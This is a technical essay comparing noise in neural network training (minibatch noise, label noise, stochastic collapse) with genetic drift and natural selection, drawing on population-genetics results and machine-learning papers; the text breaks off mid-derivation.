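A frequency lies between 0 and 1, and the frequencies of all the variants add up to 1. The change in a frequency p due to drift has variance p(1 − p)/N per generation, which is zero when p is 0 or 1.

The most literal version of the analogy treats the network's position in weight space as the average genotype of a lineage. If a trait such as height has variance v in a population, selection moves its average by v times the slope of the logarithm of fitness. Randomly drawing N parents adds a random shift with variance v/N. Stochastic gradient descent moves a weight by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss and adds noise with variance η²σ²/B, where B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples. The two descriptions match if v = η and N = B/(ησ²). With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and σ = 1, a weight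 drifts randomly like the average trait of a population of 1,000.

This effective size varies between directions and during training because σ² does. The larger problem is that a weight has no endpoints at which it could become fixed. It can leave any value and return to it later, so the theory of fixation does not apply.

Another candidate is the influence of a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out one computation. A network might contain one circuit that has memorised sums and another that works them out, and training might shift the output from one to the other. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a simplified case, a policy that is a weighted mixture of several sub-policies. If sub-policy i has share wᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, and R is the average reward of the mixture, one version of gradient ascent gives

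dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

This is the replicator equation, the standard description of selection without drift, in which a variant spreads if it does better than average. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, produces this equation, and ordinary gradient ascent produces a similar one. The shares in this mixture add up to 1 by construction, but circuits in an ordinary network don't divide a fixed total. Two circuits can both grow, they can use the same weights, and one can cancel the other's output. There is also no reason to expect the variance of the noise on them to follow p(1 − p)/N.

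The closest counterpart to a gene's frequency in a population is the probability of a behaviour under a policy. It lies between 0 and 1, it can rise only if the probabilities of other behaviours fall, and reinforcement learning samples responses from it much as a population draws parents. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that natural gradient ascent on such probabilities reproduces the replicator equation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO, which scores responses relative to one another. They found that when there are two kinds of response, the probability p of one kind changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², rather than p(1 − p) as in the replicator equation. The extra factor slows change about fourfold when p is 50% and about a hundredfold when p is 1%, so GRPO puts rare behaviours at a disadvantage that rare genes do not have.

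GRPO also changes the relative shares of equally good variants, whereas the replicator equation keeps them constant. In Rad and colleagues' model, the type of correct response that is most probable at the start eventually displaces the other correct types. Small early differences in probability, including accidental ones, can therefore grow even when rewards are equal.

Sampling responses during training only partly matches genetic drift. Language models give every response some probability above zero, so a behaviour can become too rare to sample but never disappears completely. The sampled responses adjust the policy slightly, whereas in the Wright–Fisher model each generation entirely replaces the last. Responses also share weights, so training on one can change the probability of another that was not sampled.

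### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient steps

Most formal comparisons use the weight-space picture instead. One informal proof, debated on an online forum, starts from a parent whose genome is a list of numbers. The parent has two offspring, each with a tiny random mutation of variance μ² in every direction. The first offspring becomes the next parent with probability ½ + c(F₁ − F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the offspring's fitnesses and c is the strength of selection. The average step is then 2cμ²∇F, which points in the direction in which fitness increases fastest. This is because mutations that raise fitness are selected more often than those that lower it, while mutations in directions that don't affect fitness cancel out on average.

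The proof assumes that the fitness function never changes, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, and that genes do not mix. It extends to larger populations if each mutation spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. It also extends to several mutations at once if genes mix so thoroughly that each mutation either spreads to the whole population or dies out.

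Critics object to calling this an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent. The noise has a different distribution from minibatch noise, and unless selection is weak, the effective learning rate depends on the steepness of the slope. A population spread over a complicated loss surface would also probably split into separate groups, and so resemble many training runs instead of one. Defenders answer that Adam and other practical methods alter the step size too. That is a fair answer about the average direction of training, but the chance of losing a favoured behaviour depends on the noise, and the proof does not show that the noise matches.

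Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived the noise as well. Their procedure proposes a random change to all the weights at once, with variance μ² for each weight. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), the Metropolis rule from physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature. For small mutations, the weights then follow

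dθ/dt = −(βμ²/2)∇L + white noise of variance μ²,

with one trial per unit of time. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βμ²/2 and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. The factor of ½ arises because the rule only ever rejects mutations that go uphill, which are half of them. The derivation requires βΔL to be small for a typical mutation, and it holds for any network architecture. Simulations with shallow and deep networks agreed with it.

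At zero temperature, the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The noise variance is then μ²/2, and the average step has length μ/√(2π) however steep the slope. In this case the procedure resembles clipped gradient descent.

The procedure of Whitelam and colleagues uses a single network, not a population, and its noise consists of accepted mutations, so it is not drift in the biological sense. However, a low temperature in the procedure corresponds to a large population. By Kimura's formula, when a population fixes one mutation at a time, a helpful mutation is e^(2(N−1)s) times as likely to spread as an equally harmful one. For N = 100 and s = 0.001, this ratio is 1.22. The Metropolis rule gives a ratio of the same form, with the inverse temperature β in place of 2(N − 1).

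Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr's model of a well-adapted population whose environment has just changed, so that only a few possible mutations are improvements. Kucharavy and colleagues assume that individuals have one copy of each gene, that selection is strong (Ns is much greater than 1), and that mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. Their algorithm tries N random changes to the weights on a minibatch and keeps the best. They prove that this best change approaches the gradient step on the same minibatch as N goes to infinity and the learning rate goes to zero, provided the loss is smooth and its slope is not zero.

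Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in a network with more than about 100 weights, a realistic number of random trials is unlikely to produce a change within 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet trying 20 random changes per step was enough to train a network with 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. They argue that this works because many directions are useful. When they computed gradients on different minibatches of four images, the most common angle between them was about 80 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

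This result provides little information about drift. Both methods use the same minibatch, so the noise from the data is an input to the proof and is not produced by evolution. The algorithm also always keeps the best change it has tried, whereas a real population usually loses a new useful mutation by chance. Finally, the proof assumes that Ns is large, which limits the result to cases where selection outweighs drift.

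### A common equation without a rule for the noise

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, proposed one equation for natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M sets how far a given force moves each quantity, the bias b covers other systematic changes such as momentum, and ξ is noise with mean zero. In plain stochastic gradient descent, M is the learning rate, b is zero and ξ comes from the random sampling of minibatches.

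Frank derived the first two terms from the Price equation, an identity for how an average changes. Suppose half of a population has trait value 1 and relative fitness 0.9, and the other half has value 2 and fitness 1.1. The next generation is 45% ones and 55% twos, so the average rises from 1.5 to 1.55. This increase of 0.05 equals the variance of the trait, 0.25, times the slope of fitness, 0.2. The variance therefore acts as a learning rate, and a population without variation cannot respond to selection.

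This explains why the mean terms look so similar in the two fields. But Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change", and almost any update fits it with the right choice of terms. He added the noise term to complete the equation and did not derive it from reproduction, so the law cannot show whether minibatch noise matches drift in size or shape.

### Grimmer's rule for faithful drift

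In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) derives such a noise term for asexual organisms. He begins with a population so large that chance plays no part, and represents each genotype as a list of numbers. In each generation, selection multiplies the abundance of every genotype by its fitness, and mutation then adds variance μ² to the distribution in every direction.

If an individual's fitness does not depend on how common its type is, we can divide this population into groups, calculate each group's future separately, and add the results. Each group's weight in the total grows in proportion to its average fitness. The organisms need not live apart, because the groups are only used for the calculation.

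Grimmer then follows one small group, whose genotypes have a bell-shaped distribution with average φ and variance v. In the simplest case, one generation changes these to

φ_next = φ + v∇log F and v_next = v + μ².

The population's average moves up the slope of log fitness with learning rate v, as in the Price equation. Mutation steadily widens the population until the slope varies too much across it for the formula to hold.

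To prevent this, one can stop following the whole group and continue with a narrower subgroup chosen at random. A wide bell curve is a mixture of narrower ones whose centres are themselves spread out in a bell curve. If the chosen subgroup's variance is smaller by w², the centres of the possible subgroups have variance w². Choosing one at random therefore shifts the average by a random amount with that variance. This shift is genetic drift, and its size follows from the change in v:

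w² = μ² − (v_next − v).

With a constant learning rate, the drift has the same variance as the mutations. Suppose the mutation variance, μ², is 0.0001. If the learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.009 in one step, the drift variance, w², must be 0.0011, eleven times its value at a constant rate. If the learning rate instead rises to 0.0101, the drift variance is zero. The learning rate cannot rise by more than this in one step, because a variance cannot be negative.

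The derivation requires log fitness to be nearly quadratic across the group and v to be small compared with the scale on which the slope changes. The choice of v also must not depend on the gradient at the group's current position. Replacing v with a matrix extends the rule to methods that use different learning rates in different directions. Standard Adam does not fit this rule, partly because its momentum keeps moving the weights where the current slope is zero, which evolution can do only by drift. Grimmer altered Adam so that past gradients only amplify the current gradient.

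He illustrates the role of chance with a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors and drops to zero at the walls. A lineage that continues from a random subgroup each time eventually wanders out, while one that always continues from the central subgroup never moves, because there is no fitness gradient in the corridors. The population as a whole gets out without relying on chance, since mutation spreads it along every corridor. A single network resembles one lineage, so its path can depend on drift even if the corresponding population would evolve predictably.

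Grimmer objects to Whitelam and colleagues' model of drift as heat. Most training lowers the learning rate over time, and in their model this would require the temperature of the environment or the mutation rate to change on a schedule, for no biological reason. In his own account, a falling learning rate just means following a narrower lineage, and the rule supplies the noise. This is a good objection to adjusting the temperature by hand, but it is less persuasive against a fixed temperature, which can represent a fixed population size.

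### Why minibatch noise does not follow the rule automatically

In Grimmer's scheme, random gradients and drift are separate. Gradients are random because the fitness function changes between generations, as when one generation of birds grows up among snakes and the next among cars. A random minibatch corresponds to such a random environment, and drift is additional noise. Minibatch noise weakens as the learning rate falls, whereas drift should increase under the rule. Minibatch noise also depends on how much the gradients from different training examples vary, which the rule does not include.

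Ordinary stochastic gradient descent satisfies the rule in one special case, when the mutation rate is zero and the learning rate is constant, because the rule then requires no drift. Training in this case is selection in a changing environment, and all its noise comes from changes in that environment. The closest biological counterpart of minibatch noise is therefore fluctuating selection, which Kimura treated separately from drift.

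The difference between drift and fluctuating selection matters most for rare variants. If a variant's advantage fluctuates with variance Vₛ, its frequency p changes with variance Vₛ[p(1 − p)]² per generation, compared with p(1 − p)/N for drift in a population of size N. As p falls from 50% to 1%, the variance due to drift shrinks about 25-fold and the variance due to fluctuating selection about 640-fold. Drift can eliminate the last few copies of a variant in a single generation, while fluctuating selection can only drive it towards zero more gradually.

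### Differences between a training run and a population

A training run updates one model, whereas a population contains many individuals, but this difference alone does not rule out selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs only random variation, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for improvements to build up. He illustrates this with a single combination lock, which has 23 letter wheels and does not reproduce. Finding a given phrase by trying one random combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years, but keeping each correct letter reduces the time to about ten minutes. Arthur also counts neural networks among his examples. His definition excludes neutral changes, so it extends selection, but not drift, to single systems.

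A population can also recover from bad luck in ways that a single model cannot. In Grimmer's scheme, unlucky lineages shrink relative to lucky ones, and the population as a whole is unaffected. A developer who trains a single network has only one lineage, so no luckier lineage can compensate if that one is unlucky.

Gradients also replace trial and error. A population has to wait for a useful mutation, and if its first carriers leave no offspring, it has to wait again. A training program calculates the slope for every weight at every step, even in directions the weights have never moved. If noise undoes an improvement, the next gradient usually pushes the same way again. The 98% risk of loss for a new variant with a 1% advantage therefore has no direct counterpart for a weight with a steady slope. Reinforcement learning brings back some trial and error, because a response can be rewarded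 only if the model produces it.

Training has no recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents. Recombination reduces clonal interference by bringing useful mutations together. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that it can also produce new variants suited to the shape of the fitness landscape, which random mutations rarely are. A gradient step has some of the same effect because it improves many weights at once. In that respect, a network may resemble a sexual population more than the asexual ones in most of these proofs.

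Finally, neutrality means something different in training because minibatch noise comes from the data rather than from reproduction. A gene variant with no effect on fitness still drifts, but minibatch noise does not move a weight that has no effect on the loss of any example. The weights that move randomly, with no overall direction, are those that affect the loss on individual examples but whose effects cancel over the whole dataset.

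When models learn from text that earlier models wrote, the noise does come from reproduction, as it does in genetic drift. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considered a simple model that stores only the frequency of each word. If each generation writes M words and the next learns only from those, word frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher model exactly, with M as the population size. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of being absent from a text of 10,000 words, and if it is absent, it is lost for good. If new text replaces only a tenth of the old, sampling adds a hundredth as much variance in each generation, and a word missing from the new text can survive in the old. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that neural networks trained to generate sequences depart from this model because they give some probability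 to items absent from their training data. They therefore lose variety more slowly than drift predicts, but also keep spurious items in circulation.

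## When noise changes which solution training reaches

Noise pushes apart two runs that start from the same weights but train on different minibatches. Whether they stay apart depends on the shape of the loss. In a single valley, the gradient brings both runs back towards the same path, so noise causes only small deviations and mostly affects how fast the network learns. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this noisy path a "golden path". Where the path meets a ridge between two valleys, a small push can send the runs into different valleys, and the gradient then separates them further. The paper calls this split a "fork in the road", and chance can determine what the network learns there.

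### Single-pass and repeated-data training

Most pretraining of large language models is single-pass: the network sees each example once, so every minibatch is new. Other networks go through the same data many times. Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes in both settings, using three networks:

- ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images
- ConvNext-T, another image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs
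- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the web text collection C4

The repeated-data runs used only 50,000 of the synthetic images, 128,000 of the photographs and about 100 million tokens of text. ImageNet is too small for true single-pass training, so ten passes over randomly altered photographs were used to approximate it.

Vyas and colleagues found that in single-pass training, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps on all three tasks. When they counted examples instead of steps, smaller batches did better on CIFAR-5m because they allowed more steps on the same data. Noise was therefore only a side effect of using smaller batches to get more steps, and it brought no benefit of its own.

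With repeated data, the loss on new examples followed the single-pass curves for most of training, then levelled off at a higher value for large batches than for small ones. The extra noise of small batches therefore led to better solutions here, and Vyas and colleagues accept that the golden path hypothesis fails in this setting. Solutions that fit a small training set equally well can differ greatly on new data, so noise can affect performance by changing which solution training reaches.

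A preference for some solutions over others can help even when every example is new, since weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the loss in single-pass training on CIFAR-5m. Minibatch noise did not supply a useful preference in this setting.

### A theorem for quadratic losses

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for the loss wᵀHw, where w is the list of weights and H is a fixed matrix with no negative curvature. They assume Gaussian noise ξ of the same strength everywhere. One step is then

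wₖ₊₁ = (I − 2ηH)wₖ − ηξₖ,

where I is the identity matrix. The noise has mean zero, so averaging over many runs leaves only the first term, which is the noise-free update. The average weights therefore match those of noise-free gradient descent from the same starting point at every step. The expected loss equals the noise-free loss plus a term proportional to the variance of the noise, so more noise never helps on average.

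This result depends heavily on its assumptions. A quadratic loss of this kind has no ridges where noise could send training towards one solution or another. Its curvature is also the same everywhere, so noise cannot create a bias towards flat regions, as it can in real networks.

### Cutting the noise partway through

Large-batch runs could also have lower loss because their lower noise leads them towards a better solution. To test this, Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size of a small-batch run partway through training. If noise had already led that run towards a worse solution, its loss should stay higher than that of large-batch runs even after the noise falls.

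When GPT-2-small switched from batches of 64 to batches of 512 after 2,880 steps, at the same learning rate, its loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start. The curve was shifted slightly to the right because the model had made less progress during the noisy phase. On CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without a shift. When the batch size was reduced instead, the loss jumped and then followed a small-batch curve.

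Two models with the same loss can give different answers, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assigned to each answer. They used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. If one model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. Soon after a model switched from small to large batches, its distance from a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different seeds. Small-batch models that never switched were further from the large-batch models. The result also held on CIFAR-5m when all runs started from the same initial weights.

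This is good evidence that an early noisy phase adds no lasting difference of its own, but much weaker evidence that all runs learn the same function, because the baseline is the distance between two ordinary runs, which is not zero. An average over a test set could also hide disagreement about rare inputs.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) reports the same rapid drop in loss at a much larger scale, up to a language model with 1.1 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. A developer can train with small batches, switch to large ones late in training, and reach the same loss in the same number of steps as with large batches throughout.

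Merrill and colleagues tested a gradual version of this schedule on a language model with a billion weights. Increasing the batch size during training took 43% fewer steps than using small batches throughout, and the final loss was slightly lower, by 0.0053. Using large batches throughout took 75% fewer steps but gave the highest final loss. This agrees with Vyas and colleagues' results, in which large batches did better when the number of steps was equal.

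*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that increasing the batch size affected language models and image classifiers differently, which is consistent with the distinction between single-pass and repeated-data training.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best training algorithm for a language model changed with the batch size, even after extensive tuning. This suggests that batch size affects more than the compute training takes. In one test, a sixteenfold increase in batch size partway through training opened a gap in the loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the most sharply curved 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped. The gap probably reflects how fast the network makes progress in a few steep directions, since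 runs in different valleys would differ in many more.

A theoretical study gives a reason why noise might change the timing of learning but not its order. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analysed networks that only multiply matrices. Such a network learns a task as a set of separate components. If s is the strength of a component and w is how much of it a two-layer network has learned, gradient flow gives

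dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

The learned fraction p = w/s then follows dp/dt = 2s p(1 − p), the equation for a gene variant that spreads by selection alone with an advantage of 2s. Stronger components therefore spread first. In simulations, minibatch noise delayed the learning of components but did not change their order. When the labels had no errors, the noise died away once the network had learned a component, and training ended at the same solution as gradient flow. But these networks can represent only linear functions, so their training has far fewer points where noise could change the solution than a language model's training does.

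In reinforcement learning, average scores also depend little on batch size once training is set up suitably. Li, Wang and colleagues found this for mathematics problems when they rescaled the learning rate. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, found nearly equal performance per prompt across batch sizes, as long as the batches were large enough and each was used for only one update. Splitting a batch into several updates made performance worse, even compared with collecting smaller batches. Noise cannot explain that difference, because the updates were the same size. A likelier cause is that the later updates used responses from an outdated policy.

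*AsyncWebRL* (2026) compared both the scores and the behaviour of agents trained to carry out tasks on websites with batches of 32 or 128. The small-batch run improved faster at first and fluctuated more, but after about ten hours both had reached a test reward of roughly 0.40. In both runs, the agents' actions became less varied, and they took fewer steps per task but wrote more at each step. The study attributes these habits to the loss itself, so they are a poor guide to behaviours that training rewards only weakly.

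### Random walks among equally good solutions

Noise can also move a network without pushing it over a ridge. A network with more weights than training examples usually has many solutions that fit the data perfectly, and these solutions form connected surfaces. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) note in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that with D weights and n examples, such a surface typically has D − n dimensions. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the weights can move in 950,000 independent directions without changing the training loss.

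For example, a network might have two weights, a and b, and output their product. Its only training example has the label 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, ½). These pairs form the floor of a curved valley in the loss. The curvature across the valley is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½), so the valley is narrower at the second point.

How the weights move along the floor depends on the noise. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction makes them follow a random walk, and Li, Wang and Arora show that it also pushes them steadily towards regions of lower curvature. But ordinary minibatch noise vanishes at a perfect fit. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that stochastic gradient descent then stays where it is, even if the solution performs badly on new data.

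Noise persists when no solution fits all the training data. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* by adding a new random error to the labels at every step. This has the same effect as training on two copies of each example with contradictory labels. Natural text is similar, because the same words can have several plausible continuations.

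### How label noise leads to flatter solutions

Suppose the network is on the valley floor. At each step, the training program draws a minibatch of B examples and shifts each label up or down at random by a fixed amount σ. The network now appears to make an error of size σ on every example, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this error.

The corrections change the outputs, so they push the weights across the valley instead of along it. They are strongest where the outputs are most sensitive to the weights, which is also where the curvature h is greatest. The variance of the gradient between examples is σ²h, which is proportional to the curvature. The weights therefore shake equally far in steep and gentle directions, with variance

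V = ησ²/(2B).

The shaking moves the network off the valley floor, where the shape of the walls affects its gradient. Let x be the position along the floor and y the distance from it. The loss near the floor is ½h(x)y², where h(x) is the curvature across the valley, and its slope along the valley is ½h′(x)y². Because y² is positive on both sides, kicks to the left and to the right both push the network towards lower curvature. Replacing y² with its average, V, gives an average slope of (ησ²/4B)h′(x). These tiny movements add up because no force along the floor opposes them.

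Over long periods, training thus behaves as if it were minimising

L + (ησ²/4B) tr(H),

where L is the loss without label noise and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Blanc and colleagues first proved that label noise makes a network leave a perfect solution unless this sum is at a local minimum among perfect solutions, but their analysis covered only very small movements. Damian and colleagues extended the result to longer distances and found that large learning rates penalise the highest curvatures even more. Li, Wang and Arora showed that movement over a noticeable distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². In the limit of small learning rates, label noise produces only the steady push and no random walk along the floor.

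In the two-weight network, gradient flow would keep a² − b² constant, but each training step multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the error on the noisy label. Because e is squared, errors in either direction bring the sizes of the two weights closer together. With label noise of ±0.5 and weights that start at (2, ½), a² − b² halves in roughly 230 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 27,000 at 0.01.

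In this small example, all the perfect solutions compute the same function, so moving between them doesn't change any outputs. In larger networks, such moves can change the answers to new inputs. Li, Wang and Arora analysed a model with d inputs, only κ of which matter. With label noise, the model learned the right answer from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, even when it started from very large weights. Without label noise, gradient descent from the same starting weights needs about d examples. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, it leaves at least 90% of the original squared error.

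### Random drift and a bias created by noise

Repeated runs distinguish a random walk from a bias. In a random walk, the runs spread out, but their average stays at the starting point. A bias moves the average because every run tends in the same direction, and it can also make the runs more alike.

Blanc and colleagues trained small networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, five runs from different initial weights produced five different curves, all passing through every point. Random label noise erased the differences caused by the initial weights, and ten runs converged on simple curves made of nearly straight segments. In a separate example, a network trained without label noise ended with a curve about 5.2 units long. With label noise, the network first fitted the points and then slowly simplified its curve, which ended at about 4.3 units.

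Noise can have both predictable and random effects on the same weights. In Sclocchi and Wyart's perceptron, minibatch noise enlarges the weights on inputs that carry no information about the right answer. With many inputs, the total size of these weights is almost the same in every run because random fluctuations average out. Their direction depends on chance, so a developer who repeated the training could not predict which uninformative inputs would get the largest weights.

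The steady movement towards flat regions counts as selection, even though noise causes it. Only the undirected wandering is drift. When noise shakes the weights with variance V, the average loss around a solution is higher by ½V tr(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. A flat solution therefore has a lower average loss than a sharp one with the same loss at its centre. If a safety-relevant disposition were correlated with flatness, noise would tend to produce it in every run, so repeating the training would be unlikely to remove it.

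### Survival of the flattest

Evolution can favour flat regions for a similar reason. A genotype that copies itself quickly has little advantage if most mutations ruin its offspring. Suppose one organism reproduces 1.5 times as fast as another but has 60 sites where a mutation is fatal, while the slower one has 20. The fast organism leaves more viable offspring when the mutation rate is below about 1% per site, and the slower one leaves more when the rate is above that.

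Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this with computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from one ancestor, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart. When the two competed, the slower genotype won in all 12 cases once the mutation rate was high enough. It occupied a lower but flatter fitness peak, so mutations harmed it less.

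*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that survival of the flattest is a form of natural selection rather than an alternative to it, because fitness includes robustness to mutation as well as replication speed. This matches the case of label noise, where selection acts on the average loss of the weights as the noise perturbs them. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* adds that the mutation rate at which a population loses a high, narrow fitness peak but keeps a flatter one depends on population size.

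The two processes differ in where the noise comes from. Mutations strike every direction of the genome whatever the environment, while label noise shakes weights only in directions that affect the outputs. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, built a closer counterpart to minibatches. In their model, each individual encounters a random environment in every generation. This variation increases drift, and the effective population size becomes approximately

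Nₑ = N/(1 + V_f/f²),

where N is the actual population size, f is the mean fitness and V_f is its variance between environments. If the standard deviation is half the mean, a population of 1,000 drifts like one of 800.

The variation also creates a bias against genotypes whose fitness varies a lot between environments. They lose ground as if their mean fitness were lower, and this handicap is inversely proportional to population size. In simulations with 128 individuals, random assignment to environments strengthened drift and also shifted the population towards generalists with flatter fitness peaks.

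A flatter solution is not necessarily better. The winners in Wilke and colleagues' experiments copied themselves more slowly than their competitors. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that flatness in neural networks has more to do with redundancy, where several parts of a network recognise the same feature, than with performance on new data.

### Reproducing the benefit without noise

If noise helps through a steady bias, a developer should be able to apply that bias directly, without the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 on 50,000 small images in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). They replaced minibatches with the full gradient, then changed the training procedure in stages.

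| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full gradient, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with an adjusted learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Added limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Added gradient penalty and higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gradient penalty comes from calculating how finite minibatch steps differ from gradient flow. On average, the steps follow gradient flow on the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the minibatch gradients. This penalty favours solutions where all the minibatch gradients are small. It has one term from the full gradient and another from the variation in gradients between examples. With label noise on the valley floor, the second term equals the flatness penalty (ησ²/4B) tr(H).

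Longer and more stable training recovered more than 18 of the 20 percentage points of accuracy that full-gradient training had lost. The penalty and the higher learning rate recovered the remaining 1.8. Adding the penalty to ordinary minibatch training made no significant difference, as expected if minibatches already produce the same bias. Adding random noise to the full gradient did not close the gap. Accuracy was 79% with one type of noise and 61% with another.

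Geiping and colleagues then removed the remaining randomness. The earlier runs had used randomly shifted and mirrored images, so the researchers prepared ten altered versions of each image in advance and trained on all of them at every step. The initial weights now determined every step, apart from rounding. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for minibatch training on the same enlarged dataset. Training on minibatches in a fixed order had reached 95.25% in the original setting.

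For these classifiers, the benefit of minibatches can come from a predictable bias toward certain solutions, which a formula can reproduce, so the benefit does not depend on luck. Full-gradient training did need ten times as many passes through the data, however. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can still disagree on up to a tenth of the images, and a deterministic procedure can reach different solutions from different initial weights.

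## How noise can erase a component that training favours

Minibatch noise can remove part of a network even when the full gradient favours keeping it. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens and reports signs of it in image classifiers. Collapse can leave a network with a higher training loss, whereas the bias towards flat solutions moves it among solutions that fit the data equally well.

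### Regions that training cannot leave

An invariant set is a region of weight space that stochastic gradient descent cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or choice of minibatches. One example is a neuron whose weights are all zero. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function φ to the sum, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. With one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v, it contributes vφ(wx) to the output for an input x. If e is the network's error on an example and the loss is ½e², the gradient is

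- eφ(wx) for the outgoing weight v
- evφ′(wx)x for the incoming weight w

Most modern networks use an activation function with φ(0) = 0. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, both parts of the gradient are zero on every example, so no minibatch can move the weights, even if the neuron would be useful.

Another invariant set contains the networks in which two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. The two neurons give the same output on every example and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron for the rest of training.

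Both cases follow from a symmetry. Swapping two neurons of a layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, so the loss is the same on both sides of the region where the two neurons are identical. The slope across that region is therefore zero for each example. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets in which one neuron is dead and 9,900 in which two neurons are identical. In networks with residual connections, which add the output of one layer to that of a later layer, the conditions are stricter because the connected neurons in both layers must meet them.

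### How a component can shrink while its average grows

Training rarely starts inside an invariant set, so the weights have to approach one from outside. Let θ be the distance from the set. Close to the set, each example's gradient is roughly proportional to θ, and so are the systematic push and the noise. The stochastic equation for training then becomes

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW,

which is known as geometric Brownian motion. The component grows on average at rate μ, and ζ is the strength of the proportional noise.

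Proportional gains and losses do not cancel. A quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its starting value. For a small proportional change r, the logarithm changes by about r − r²/2. Over a short time dt, r has mean μ dt and r² has mean ζ² dt, so the logarithm of θ moves at an average rate of

μ − ζ²/2.

After time t, log θ is normally distributed, with mean equal to its starting value plus (μ − ζ²/2)t and variance ζ²t. If μ is positive but less than ζ²/2, the component shrinks towards zero in the typical run, although its average over all runs keeps growing.

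This example uses the invented values μ = 0.01 and ζ² = 0.03 over 1,000 units of time. The noise variance ζ² is proportional to the noise temperature η/B, so quadrupling the batch size B reduces ζ² to 0.0075.

| Batch size | Average over runs | Median run | Runs that end above their start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22,000-fold growth | shrinks to 0.7% | 18% |
| Twice as large | 22,000-fold growth | 12-fold growth | 74% |
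| Four times as large | 22,000-fold growth | 500-fold growth | 99% |

The average is the same in every row because it depends only on μ. With the original batch size, a few runs with enormous growth account for nearly all of that average. In a real network, growth would slow once the component was large enough to perform its function.

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. At each step, a weight either becomes zero or grows by a factor greater than 2, with equal probability. If the factor is 2.2, the weight averaged across runs grows by 10% per step. But after ten steps, the weight survives in only one run in 1,024, where it is about 2,700 times its original size.

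### The condition in terms of curvature and noise

Near an invariant set at θ = 0, the growth rate μ is the negative of the curvature of the loss, −L″(0). The noise enters through D, which is half the noise variance per unit of time and contains the factor η/B. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts the weights if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

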